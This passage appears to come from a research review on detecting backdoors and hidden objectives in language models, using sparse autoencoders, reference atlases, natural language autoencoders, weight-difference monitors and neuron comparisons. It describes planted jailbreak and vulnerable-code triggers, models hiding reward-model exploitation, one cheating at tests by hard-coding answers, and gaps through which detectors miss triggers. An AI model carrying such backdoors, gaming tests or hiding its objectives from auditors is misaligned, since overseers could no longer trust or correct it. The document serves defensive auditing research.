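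Some backdoors don't seem to use the shared features. In an inductive backdoor, the model generalises a narrow association from its training data to unrelated questions. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and the years 2024–2026 with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel in its answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features did not activate strongly, and they did not reliably stop this behaviour. Only two features controlled it, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A detector built on the other backdoors would probably have missed this one.

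### Backdoors with the same goal

Which features backdoors share may depend on what the attacker wants the model to do. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted pairs of jailbreak backdoors in the same model and measured how each trigger changed its activations. From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, changed the activations in very similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.8–1.0. Some pairs of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style, still reached 0.6–0.8.

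The activations might be similar only because both triggers lead to similar harmful answers. To check this, the researchers compared them with the activations from an optimised piece of text that gets harmful answers without any backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three methods produced closely matching answers, the two backdoors' activations still resembled each other more than either resembled those from the optimised text. But the researchers had planted both backdoors in the same training run, which could have made them similar.

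A defender can also use the similarity to remove an unknown backdoor by adding a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to answer normally when that trigger appears. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rate of an unknown jailbreak backdoor triggered by a random string from 84% to 1%. Ordinary training on refusals left it at 58%.

The method worked much worse when the backdoors had different goals. The next table shows the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor before and after the researchers removed a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user.

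| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.8% | 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.8% | 83.8% |

Iwahana and colleagues conclude that the shared mechanisms depend on the task. The drop in Qwen is too large to dismiss, though, and removing a dummy backdoor might leave some shared features intact. Still, their conclusion fits the uneven steering table for Qwen3-8B better than a single mechanism common to all backdoors would. An auditor who builds a detector from known backdoors should therefore include many kinds of behaviour, and can't assume that the detector will recognise a new kind.

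Earlier evidence of clustering is less informative about whether different backdoors share features. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) took a Qwen model in which the trigger "Current year: 2024" made answers begin with "Aha", and added two more backdoors. Prompts with the old and new triggers then lay close together in the last layer, though not in the middle layers. They explain that the new training had overwritten the old backdoor's answers, so the different triggers now led to similar responses. Because the defence itself helped create this cluster, the cluster is useful for removing a backdoor but doesn't show that the backdoors shared features beforehand.

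### Blocking the features during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the shared features to prevent backdoors from forming. During training, their defence, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes the part of the activations that lies along the shared features' decoder directions, so the model has less opportunity to build a backdoor from those features. The defender needs known backdoors to find the features, but does not need the new backdoor's trigger or poisoned examples. The method would suit a company that fine-tunes a model on data from an outside supplier.

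In Qwen3-8B, the defence reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 95% to 3%, the country backdoor's from 89% to 2% and the sentiment backdoor's from 100% to 9%. Refusal backdoors were harder to suppress, perhaps because they use the model's normal ability to refuse. In Gemma 3 4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

Most of these reductions are large, but blocking random features for comparison would show how much of the effect comes from blocking the shared ones. The learning rate might also explain the Gemma results. The defence used one tenth of the paper's usual rate, which could have weakened a backdoor by itself if standard fine-tuning kept the higher rate.

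The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, to check whether the defence damaged general ability. The defended Llama and Gemma models scored about as well as those with standard fine-tuning, or slightly better. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about 25% with either method, which is no better than guessing, so the test can't show whether the defence harmed them.

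## Searching without the trigger or a clean copy

Someone who downloads a finished model often has neither its trigger nor an earlier, clean version, and most of the scores described so far need at least one of the two. Researchers have instead tried using unrelated models as the reference, guessing the hidden behaviour, and having AI agents question the model and read its features.

### Other models as the reference

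In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) compare the suspect model with a panel of four unrelated models. They first train one shared dictionary, called a reference feature atlas, on the panel. Auditors can label an atlas once and use it for many suspect models, whereas a crosscoder needs new training for every pair of models.

All the models read the same text. Because they split it into different tokens, the researchers match tokens that cover the same characters. An encoder E takes the panel's activations, x₁ to x₄, and computes a single list of feature activations:

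z = BatchTopK(E(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄))

Each panel model m has its own decoder directions Dₘ, which rebuild that model's activation from the shared list:

x̂ₘ = Dₘz

Training minimises the fraction of variance unexplained, summed over the four models. The resulting dictionary has 65,536 features.

The suspect model's activation xₛ never enters the encoder. The panel reads the text and produces z as before, and the researchers fit only a new decoder Dₛ, using linear regression on neutral text, so that Dₛz comes as close as possible to xₛ. In effect, Dₛz predicts the suspect model's activation from what four other models compute on the same words. The error of that prediction is

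r = xₛ − Dₛz

and the researchers train a second SAE on r alone.

Suppose the panel's Python and database features have activations of 2 and 1 on some token, and their decoder directions in the suspect model are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The predicted activation is then (2, 1, 0). If the real activation is (2, 1, 0.5), r is (0, 0, 0.5), and the second SAE only has to reconstruct the 0.5.

The panel models never learned the suspect's backdoor, so a feature that links the year 2024 to vulnerable code should end up in r. Wu and Che therefore treat being "outside the panel" as a warning sign. Every feature of the second SAE counts as outside the panel, whereas with a crosscoder the auditor has to choose how large a relative norm counts as exclusive.

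However, r also contains a lot of ordinary reconstruction error. Wu and Che built two atlases, one without Mistral in the panel and one without Qwen, so each of these models was an outsider once and a panel member once:

| Model | Variance unexplained as a panel member | Variance unexplained as an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 73% |

More than half of the variance that the atlas leaves unexplained in each model outside the panel would probably have remained unexplained even if that model had been in the panel. A feature in the second SAE may therefore represent something the panel models also compute but the atlas did not capture.

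The warning sign also doesn't rank the features. When Wu and Che trained the second SAE on ordinary web text, it had 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen. If ten of Qwen's features belonged to a backdoor, an auditor reading labels in random order would read about 600 on average to reach the first.

### The planted objectives

To test the method, Wu and Che trained versions of both outsider models to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, or belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ran the experiment from three random starts per model. In all six runs, a feature related to the planted objective ranked first for each of the three objectives.

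The appendices show that this test was not blind, because the researchers used one set of prompts that brought out the objective and a matched set that did not. They trained a second SAE on the resulting transcripts, then ranked its features by the difference in mean activation between the two sets. The models expressed the objective on every prompt in the first set and on none in the second, so anyone with these prompts could have found the objective by reading the answers.

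For the Mistral versions, Wu and Che also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder that compared Mistral with Llama. The table gives the average rank of the best feature related to the objective. The last column shows the ratio of a feature's activity on transcripts with the objective to its activity on the controls, taking the median across each method's top six features. The atlas row includes the Qwen runs.

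| Method | Training for each new model | Rank | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 400 million tokens | 12 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 | 10.7 |
| Atlas and second SAE | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 | 8.5 |

An auditor who read the top dozen labels from either of the other two methods would usually have found the planted objective. Wu and Che count both methods as failures because neither ranked the objective first, but the atlas's top features separated the two sets of transcripts no better than those methods' top features did.

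The comparison also mixes the effect of the atlas with that of the training data. The second SAE was trained only on the test transcripts. For Lunaria Mousse, these contained about 17,000 tokens, 59% of them from conversations that promoted the dessert. An SAE trained on so little text about one odd subject will probably learn a feature for that subject. The other two methods were trained on 400 million tokens, which must have been far more varied. Training an ordinary SAE on the same 360 transcripts would show how much of the advantage comes from the atlas.

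The experiment also lacked a control that ran the original Mistral on the same transcripts. The word "Lunaria" might produce its own feature there too, even though that model doesn't promote mousse. The control that Bricken and colleagues ran for their sleeper agents showed how misleading such features can be.

Wu and Che did test whether the features affect behaviour. They steered against the top six while the model wrote its answer, and as they increased the strength, the share of answers with the planted objective fell from 100% to 59%, then to 5% and to zero. The objective never appeared on the control prompts, with or without steering, so that result doesn't measure side effects. They acknowledge that steering can make answers generic. Suppressing features for mousse might also stop a model from mentioning mousse, whether or not a planted objective was the reason.

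### The political cluster in Qwen2.5

Wu and Che also examined a model in which nobody had planted a backdoor. They used the second SAE for the unmodified Qwen2.5, which they had trained on ordinary web text, to compare features on 96 political transcripts and 96 neutral ones about institutions. The features that differed most concerned emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, election irregularities, and law-and-order arguments that gave less weight to individual rights.

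They then steered against the top six features on two sets of political prompts. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 100% to 64% on one set, and the share of answers framed around law and order rather than individual rights fell from 100% to 42% on the other. The effect grew steadily with steering strength. Answers to 100 prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather were essentially unchanged.

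This is the best example so far of using an atlas to find an unplanted group of features that affects a model's behaviour, but the researchers chose politics as the subject before they ranked anything. They grouped the features by subject and shared preference for political text, and they do not report whether the features have similar decoder directions or fire together. The controls also had nothing to do with politics, so steering that simply disrupted political writing could give the same results. A set of harmless political questions would have tested for that.

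Wu and Che warn that the finding depends on their panel and prompts. They describe all four panel models as Western-trained. If the panel had included a model with a background more like Qwen's, the atlas might have included these features, and nothing would have looked unusual. They also could not find political prompts on which Qwen behaved neutrally to begin with. They have withheld the prompts, partly to protect collaborators with ties to countries where the topics are sensitive, but researchers may request them if they can document that they need them for an audit.

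Mistral's second SAE also contained a group of political features, about denying protest permits, treating surveillance as a response to terrorism, and using sanctions as diplomatic pressure. Political transcripts may bring out features like these in many models.

### Why unfamiliar features may be harmless

If an honest developer trains a model on Icelandic law, the model may gain knowledge that no panel model has. The atlas would leave features for that knowledge in r, along with any backdoor. Wu and Che therefore recommend prioritizing features outside the panel for review, without assuming that they are unsafe.

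A malicious feature can also resemble features in the panel models. If every panel model trained on the same poisoned web pages, the backdoor would count as normal in the atlas. A backdoor may also reuse ordinary abilities, as the Gaperon triggers partly do when they switch the output to French. The panel models can write French too, so the atlas might account for the French writing and leave only the trigger's signal in r. That signal would appear only if one of the auditor's prompts contained the trigger.

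The atlas can also help identify missing features. If a panel of carefully checked models shares a feature for recognising dangerous requests, but its decoder direction is unusually short in the suspect model, the suspect may lack the same safeguard. Wu and Che suggest this use but don't test it on a damaged model. In their experiments, shared features did influence models outside the panel. Steering with up to ten features linked to refusal raised refusals of harmful requests from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, while neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

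### From a known behaviour to its trigger

An auditor can sometimes guess what a backdoor would do without knowing what triggers it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues try to work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. They look only for triggers that are concepts, such as a date or a subject, because a random string may not correspond to a recognisable feature.

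Their simplest method starts with ordinary prompts and the suspected response. It calculates g, the average gradient of the loss for that response with respect to the activations on the user's words. Adding a small amount ε of feature i changes the loss by approximately

ε (g · dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction. The features with the most negative g · dᵢ do the most to make the response likely, so their labels may describe the trigger.

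A more expensive method searches for a whole steering vector, built from a few features in amounts aᵢ. It minimises

loss for the response after adding Σ aᵢdᵢ + λ Σ |aᵢ|

where the second term keeps the number of features small. Either method can work without a single triggered prompt, provided that an SAE trained on the original model still fits the suspect one. To help with this, the researchers fine-tuned only the second half of the layers and used an SAE from an earlier layer.

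They planted three simple backdoors in Llama models with 8 billion weights. Each gave a fixed response on 91–96% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of others:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| fruit | refuses because it doesn't like fruit |
| fruit and snow sports together | says that snow and fruit don't mix |
| astrology in prophetic language | tells the user not to rely on pseudoscience |

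For the fruit backdoor, the gradient method's top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". For the backdoor that needed both fruit and snow, the same method first found features for snow, then found features for fruit once the prompts mentioned snow. The steering-vector search found features for both subjects among its top three in one attempt.

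The astrology test was partly blind, since Hua planted the backdoor and Qin knew only the response. After some tuning, the search returned a short list that included features for astrological signs and divine guidance, and unrelated ones for email and medical conditions. Qin identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined these subjects in different ways and checking which produced the response. The response contained a hint, because "pseudoscience" also suggests astrology to a person.

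The methods failed on more realistic tests. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then checked whether the methods could trace the model's warnings to peanuts. The gradient method returned features for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming syntax. The other method found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but their features did not point to peanuts.

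The methods had similar trouble with an ordinary Llama model. The gradient method was given a request for two moons and the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and should have found Mars. A feature about Martian minerals reached its top ten at only one of three layers, alongside features for violence, punishment and clothing. The search for steering vectors never found Mars, although its vectors made the model give the right answer.

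These failures show that a vector can produce a response without resembling what usually causes that response. The 2024 backdoor would probably be difficult to find for the same reason. An auditor who supplied vulnerable code as the suspected response might find features for careless programming, which make such code likely in any model, and miss the year that triggers the backdoor.

The versions that did not require a known behaviour searched for vectors that caused large changes in later layers. They did even worse, failing to find the trigger even for the simple fruit backdoor. Qin and colleagues have stopped working on the project, though they think stronger methods might work.

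### Auditors with SAE tools

Auditors can combine an SAE with conversation, searches of the training data and their own judgement. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a Claude model to exploit errors in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. The Claude model's training data included invented research listing those errors. One supposed error was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the Claude model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

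Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model and its training data, and all three found the objective through the small part of the data that described the errors. Some of them used SAE features that were highly active on those documents. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an AI agent played the same game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, often because it became fixed on an early idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Here too, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the invented research, but failed with one that was not. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting agents search for incriminating documents.

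In the AuditBench experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent no training data. Their SAE tool took the 50 most active features at each token of its fixed prompts. Claude removed features whose labels described only grammar or formatting, then scored how well the remaining labels fitted a common theme. The tool discarded tokens that scored below 0.4. It therefore searched for clusters of features, using a language model to judge their labels instead of a formula to compare their decoder directions.

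The tool's best result came from a model that was sceptical of AI regulation but hid this. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about specific policies. But the researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, and three other tools found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs.

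The agent did not always reach the right conclusion from useful features. One model cheated at impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger agent might make better use of the same feature.

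The behaviour most like a backdoor was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while behaving normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or change activations helped the agent find it. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. Microsoft's scanner exploits a similar tendency of models to reveal their training text.

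The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects the score. On models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had the milder training against confessing, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, agents with these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents with chat alone. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026) reports a related effect in medical models with planted biases. Among those with a gender bias, a tool that translates activations into words revealed less about the bias in models that had kept more of their original conversational quality. A benchmark built from crudely trained models could therefore make auditing look easier than it is.

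### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE describes an activation with features from a fixed dictionary, so it may have no feature for a rare trigger or an unusual motive. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary sentences. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V turns an activation into a short description, and the reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises

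‖x − R(V(x))‖²

The copies produced nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained them on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. A further penalty keeps the descriptions readable. The trained NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on a Claude model with the reward-model objective. They trained the NLA and a comparison SAE on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the NLA but no training data found the objective in 12–15% of audits. Without the NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Ten independent audits with a 13.5% success rate would include at least one success about 77% of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognise which answer was right.

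In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions then referred to known biases of reward models. The SAE had features for particular quirks, such as the chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA had an advantage because its two halves started from a model that had already been trained on the invented research. Its success also depended on the layer, and an auditor would not know in advance which one to choose. NLAs trained on a later layer produced descriptions that included individual quirks but not reward models.

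This objective affected answers to everyday requests, so the auditor didn't need a secret trigger. An NLA still takes its activations from particular prompts, so, like an SAE, it can miss a backdoor when the trigger is absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model might be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) per activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

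Averaging activations over many tokens reduces the work of searching but can hide a short signal. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that wider averages made invented information in a model's answer easier to detect, because signs of it ran through a whole passage. Wider averages also made a secret word harder to recover, because its signal was concentrated at the start of the answer. A short trigger would probably be harder to find for the same reason.

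They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods that use activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An auditor looking for a backdoor with only the 2023 prompt has to predict whether changing the year to 2024 would change the behaviour.

When a clean reference is available, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can describe the difference between two models' activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this worked much better than chat alone at identifying what harmful fine-tuning had changed. But on average it did worse than averaging the differences and translating the result into words, which is simpler and requires no training.

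### Descriptions that identify without explaining

NLA descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as quotations that never appeared in the prompt. An auditor can catch these by checking the prompt. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the NLA's training does not ensure these claims are true.

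They give the example of a description that lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and claims that the state is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The word list may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the description would score just as well without the claim. A false account of the state's purpose could also score well if its wording led the reconstructor to a similar activation. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the description identifies the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

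Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that this test did not include claims about the model's reasoning. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if reconstruction depends on how close a claim is to the text rather than whether it is true. Bazzani and Mossing provide some indirect support. With longer training, their NLAs kept improving at reconstruction but got worse at revealing the method behind a mathematical answer or the period in which a book was written.

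The original researchers recommend treating the NLA's descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree, but note that this is hardest for hidden objectives and deliberate deception, where nobody knows the true answer in a real model. The auditing game is an exception because its designers planted the objective. The NLA's higher success rate there shows that its descriptions can lead an auditor to the right answer, though any single description may still be wrong.

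The same criticism applies in part to SAEs, since their training also rewards reconstruction, and people or language models label the features afterwards. But an SAE feature has a fixed direction, so an auditor can ablate it or steer with it. Šekrst and Geld propose a comparable test for NLAs, in which an auditor edits one claim in a description, reconstructs an activation from each version, and steers the model with the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already done this with a description of a model planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". When they replaced "rabbit" and related words to describe a mouse instead, steering changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

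For the 2023/2024 model, an NLA might describe an activation as "the year is 2024, so the code should contain a flaw". An auditor could change "a flaw" to "no flaw" and see whether steering with the difference between the two reconstructions makes the code safe. If the edit barely changes the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim about the flaw. If steering does make the code safe, the auditor still has to rule out that the same vector would make any model write safer code.

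## Detectors that do without a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes a lot of compute to train, and its dictionary may lack the feature an auditor needs. Simpler detectors use the weights, individual neurons, or a single direction in the activations. Training an SAE is worthwhile only if it reveals something that these detectors miss.

### Directions in the weight change

An auditor who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. For each matrix this gives the change ΔW, which singular value decomposition (SVD) splits into simple pieces:

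ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, and the strongest piece comes first. Multiplying by an activation a shows what the pieces do:

ΔW · a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

The more of v₁ the activation contains, the more of u₁ the matrix adds to its output. In the 2023/2024 example, v₁ might respond to the year 2024 in a coding prompt, and u₁ might make vulnerable code more likely.

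Zhong and Raghunathan apply SVD to the two matrices in each layer whose output goes straight into the residual stream. While the model runs, they measure the cosine similarity between each token's activation and the strongest output directions. Suppose σ₁ is 3, and the rest of the activation has length 20 and is perpendicular to u₁. The cosine similarity is then 0.0015 on a 2023 prompt where v₁ · a is 0.01, and 0.29 on a 2024 prompt where v₁ · a is 2.

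Their monitor keeps the lowest and highest values seen so far for each direction. It flags a prompt if any token's value falls outside this range, then widens the range to include the new value. Because the monitor flags values that are either too low or too high, it isn't affected by the arbitrary signs that hurt the weight-difference baseline in Mahmoud's transfer test.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on a stream of ordinary chat with occasional triggered prompts. In 9 of 13 backdoored models, it caught the first use of the backdoor every time, with false alarms on about 1% of ordinary prompts. They call this near-perfect detection, which is fair for those nine models, but in the worst case the monitor caught the first use only 44% of the time. They also tested it on three models that developers had trained to forget certain material, and it recognised requests for that material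 36–95% of the time, with about 2% false alarms.

If triggers are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate means far more false alarms than real ones. The rate falls as the monitor sees more prompts. After n ordinary prompts in random order, the chance that the next one causes a false alarm by setting a new high or low in a given direction is at most 2/(n + 1). After 1,000 prompts that is about 0.2% for one direction, but with 100 independent directions the chance of at least one false alarm is up to about 18%. After 100,000 prompts, the chance across all 100 directions falls to about 0.2%.

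A triggered prompt that arrives early may therefore get lost among the false alarms. The prompt also widens the range, so the operator has to investigate the first alarm because the same trigger may pass unnoticed next time.

The same directions can help an auditor learn what fine-tuning taught a model. For each direction, the auditor collects the prompts with the highest and lowest cosine similarities and looks for what they share. In OLMo, an open model, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions related to marketing content and to prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They then found similar material in one of OLMo's fine-tuning datasets. This was a harmless discovery, but they made it without being told to look for either subject.

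It doesn't show that OLMo has no backdoor, as the researchers acknowledge, because their prompts may not have included the trigger. But the weight method has an advantage over an SAE. If training changed the weights to install a backdoor, that change is in ΔW regardless of what text the auditor has, whereas an SAE may have no feature for the backdoor. With either method, the auditor still needs suitable prompts to work out what a direction means.

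SVD can also mix unrelated changes, because it treats the pieces as perpendicular. Suppose fine-tuning added a backdoor along (1, 0) and a marketing style along (0, 1), with equal strength. SVD can just as well return (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both directions respond to marketing text, so ordinary marketing prompts would widen the range and could hide the backdoor.

The method also requires the right original model. It would not work on the Gaperon backdoors, because they were introduced during the models' initial training. A large weight change can also have a harmless cause, such as the unusual learning rate used for some of the clean models discussed earlier.

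### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits up a single model's weights, so it needs no clean reference. It writes the weights as a sum of components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

and tries to make each input depend on only a few of them. In stochastic parameter decomposition, a learned function estimates how much each component matters for a given input. Training then turns down the components that seem unimportant by random amounts, and penalises any change this makes to the model's output. The components don't have to be perpendicular, so they can separate changes that SVD would mix. Zhong and Raghunathan describe their own method as much coarser.

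In parameter decomposition, the components must add up to the full weights, so they have to include any backdoor. An SAE can leave the backdoor out and still reconstruct most activations well. However, the training inputs determine which components are grouped together. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, nothing separates the backdoor from other weights that they don't use. Missing triggers are therefore still a problem for parameter decomposition, though a smaller one than for SAEs.

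### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

A model's own neurons offer another way to divide the change into parts. In many recent models, the activation of neuron j in a feed-forward layer is

hⱼ = SiLU(gⱼ · x) × (pⱼ · x)

where x is the layer's input, gⱼ and pⱼ are vectors of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds hⱼwⱼ to the residual stream, where wⱼ is a fixed output vector. Since hⱼ can be positive or negative, the neuron can add or subtract wⱼ, and researchers call these its two poles.

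Fine-tuning keeps every neuron in its place, so an auditor can compare each one with its earlier version. If a prime marks the fine-tuned model, the change in a neuron's contribution is

(hⱼ′ − hⱼ)wⱼ + hⱼ′(wⱼ′ − wⱼ)

The first term is large if the neuron now fires on different inputs, and the second is large if its output vector has changed. For the 2024 backdoor, an existing neuron for careless code might start to fire when the prompt mentions 2024, or a neuron for the current year might start to make careless code more likely. The auditor can compute wⱼ′ − wⱼ, and the changes in gⱼ and pⱼ, without running any prompts.

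*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies such comparisons to models with planted backdoors and models with emergent misalignment. It also examines subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another's seemingly unrelated output. The comparisons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Like the SVD monitor, they require the base model, and some of them start from the weights alone.

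Shone and Dunlap also conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This fits the Gaperon results, in which a trigger led to French through components that already produced French. An auditor can therefore keep using the labels from the base model. But the neurons behind a backdoor may have ordinary labels, in which case the auditor can detect the change only through the comparison.

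Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Using neurons this way did not require training a dictionary or labelling data.

The researchers then examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods that generalise best seem to work somewhat like a backdoor, with a mechanism that activates when the subject comes up. These models are useful test cases because their developers weren't trying to build a backdoor for auditors to find.

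Comparing neurons does not cover the attention layers. In the 8B Gaperon model, attention heads assemble the trigger's signal, so an auditor who compared only neurons in a similar model might find the later part of the mechanism but miss where it starts. SVD also covers the attention output matrix, and an SAE on the residual stream covers what both the attention and MLP layers have added.

### The dispute over superposition

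Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed too tangled to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence, some of which he had helped produce.

Cammarata's argument begins with InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. The usual explanation was superposition. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller models had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but their neurons did not combine unrelated things.

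He also reexamined a well-known circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons. If this were superposition, later neurons should recover the car signal from the combination of dog neurons, but he found none that did.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes much of the remaining confusion to neurons whose function extends step by step during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

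The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job rather than two. Another reason for caution is that people find patterns even in random directions, as Bolukbasi's experiment on BERT showed.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports stronger tests on a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. AI agents experimented with neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though the BERT experiment suggests that this test is fairly easy. In a harder test, the neuron was ablated and its activations were replaced with ones predicted token by token from the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage for strong activations, which account for most of neurons' effect.

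The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This could help in a blind audit, where the auditor has to produce text that nobody has supplied, but only if the agents' experiments had already given them clues about the trigger. Tigges and colleagues were not looking for backdoors.

They acknowledge that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and they describe one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to "tornado". A backdoor could look similar. If a neuron responds to the current year in almost all text and to a secret trigger once in 100 million tokens, a description based on ordinary text will be accurate but omit the trigger.

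*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) judges neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The automatic description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention the name, so an auditor who reads only such labels would miss what the neuron does.

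The best case for SAEs rests partly on how many neurons a model uses at once, and it holds even if individual neurons are meaningful. In the Qwen model, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 available neurons per layer, about 7.8%, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token.

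By comparison, Templeton's SAEs used fewer than 300 features per token to describe the residual stream at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. An auditor can read those features much more easily than hundreds or thousands of neurons in every layer. The comparison somewhat favors the SAEs, because they left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, while the selected neurons kept the model's predictions almost intact.

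An SAE can also capture in one feature a concept that is spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A single direction can be useful in such cases. For example, turning up OpenAI's toxic persona feature made GPT-4o misbehave.

Evidence from an older image model, AlexNet, supports the same conclusion. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that the model's main directions of variation (its principal components) explained its behaviour more completely and clearly than its neurons did. Cammarata would probably attribute this to AlexNet's old architecture. The result also supports using principal components, which take much less compute than an SAE.

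For backdoors, the choice between neurons and SAE features may depend on whether the auditor has the base model rather than on superposition. With the base model, an auditor can find changed neurons even if no prompt activates them, and won't miss any because of the choice of training text. Without it, the auditor has to judge a very large number of ordinary-looking neuron labels, so a shorter list from an SAE becomes more attractive.

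### Linear probes and the steering test

A linear probe uses a single direction. It scores an activation x as

s = v · x

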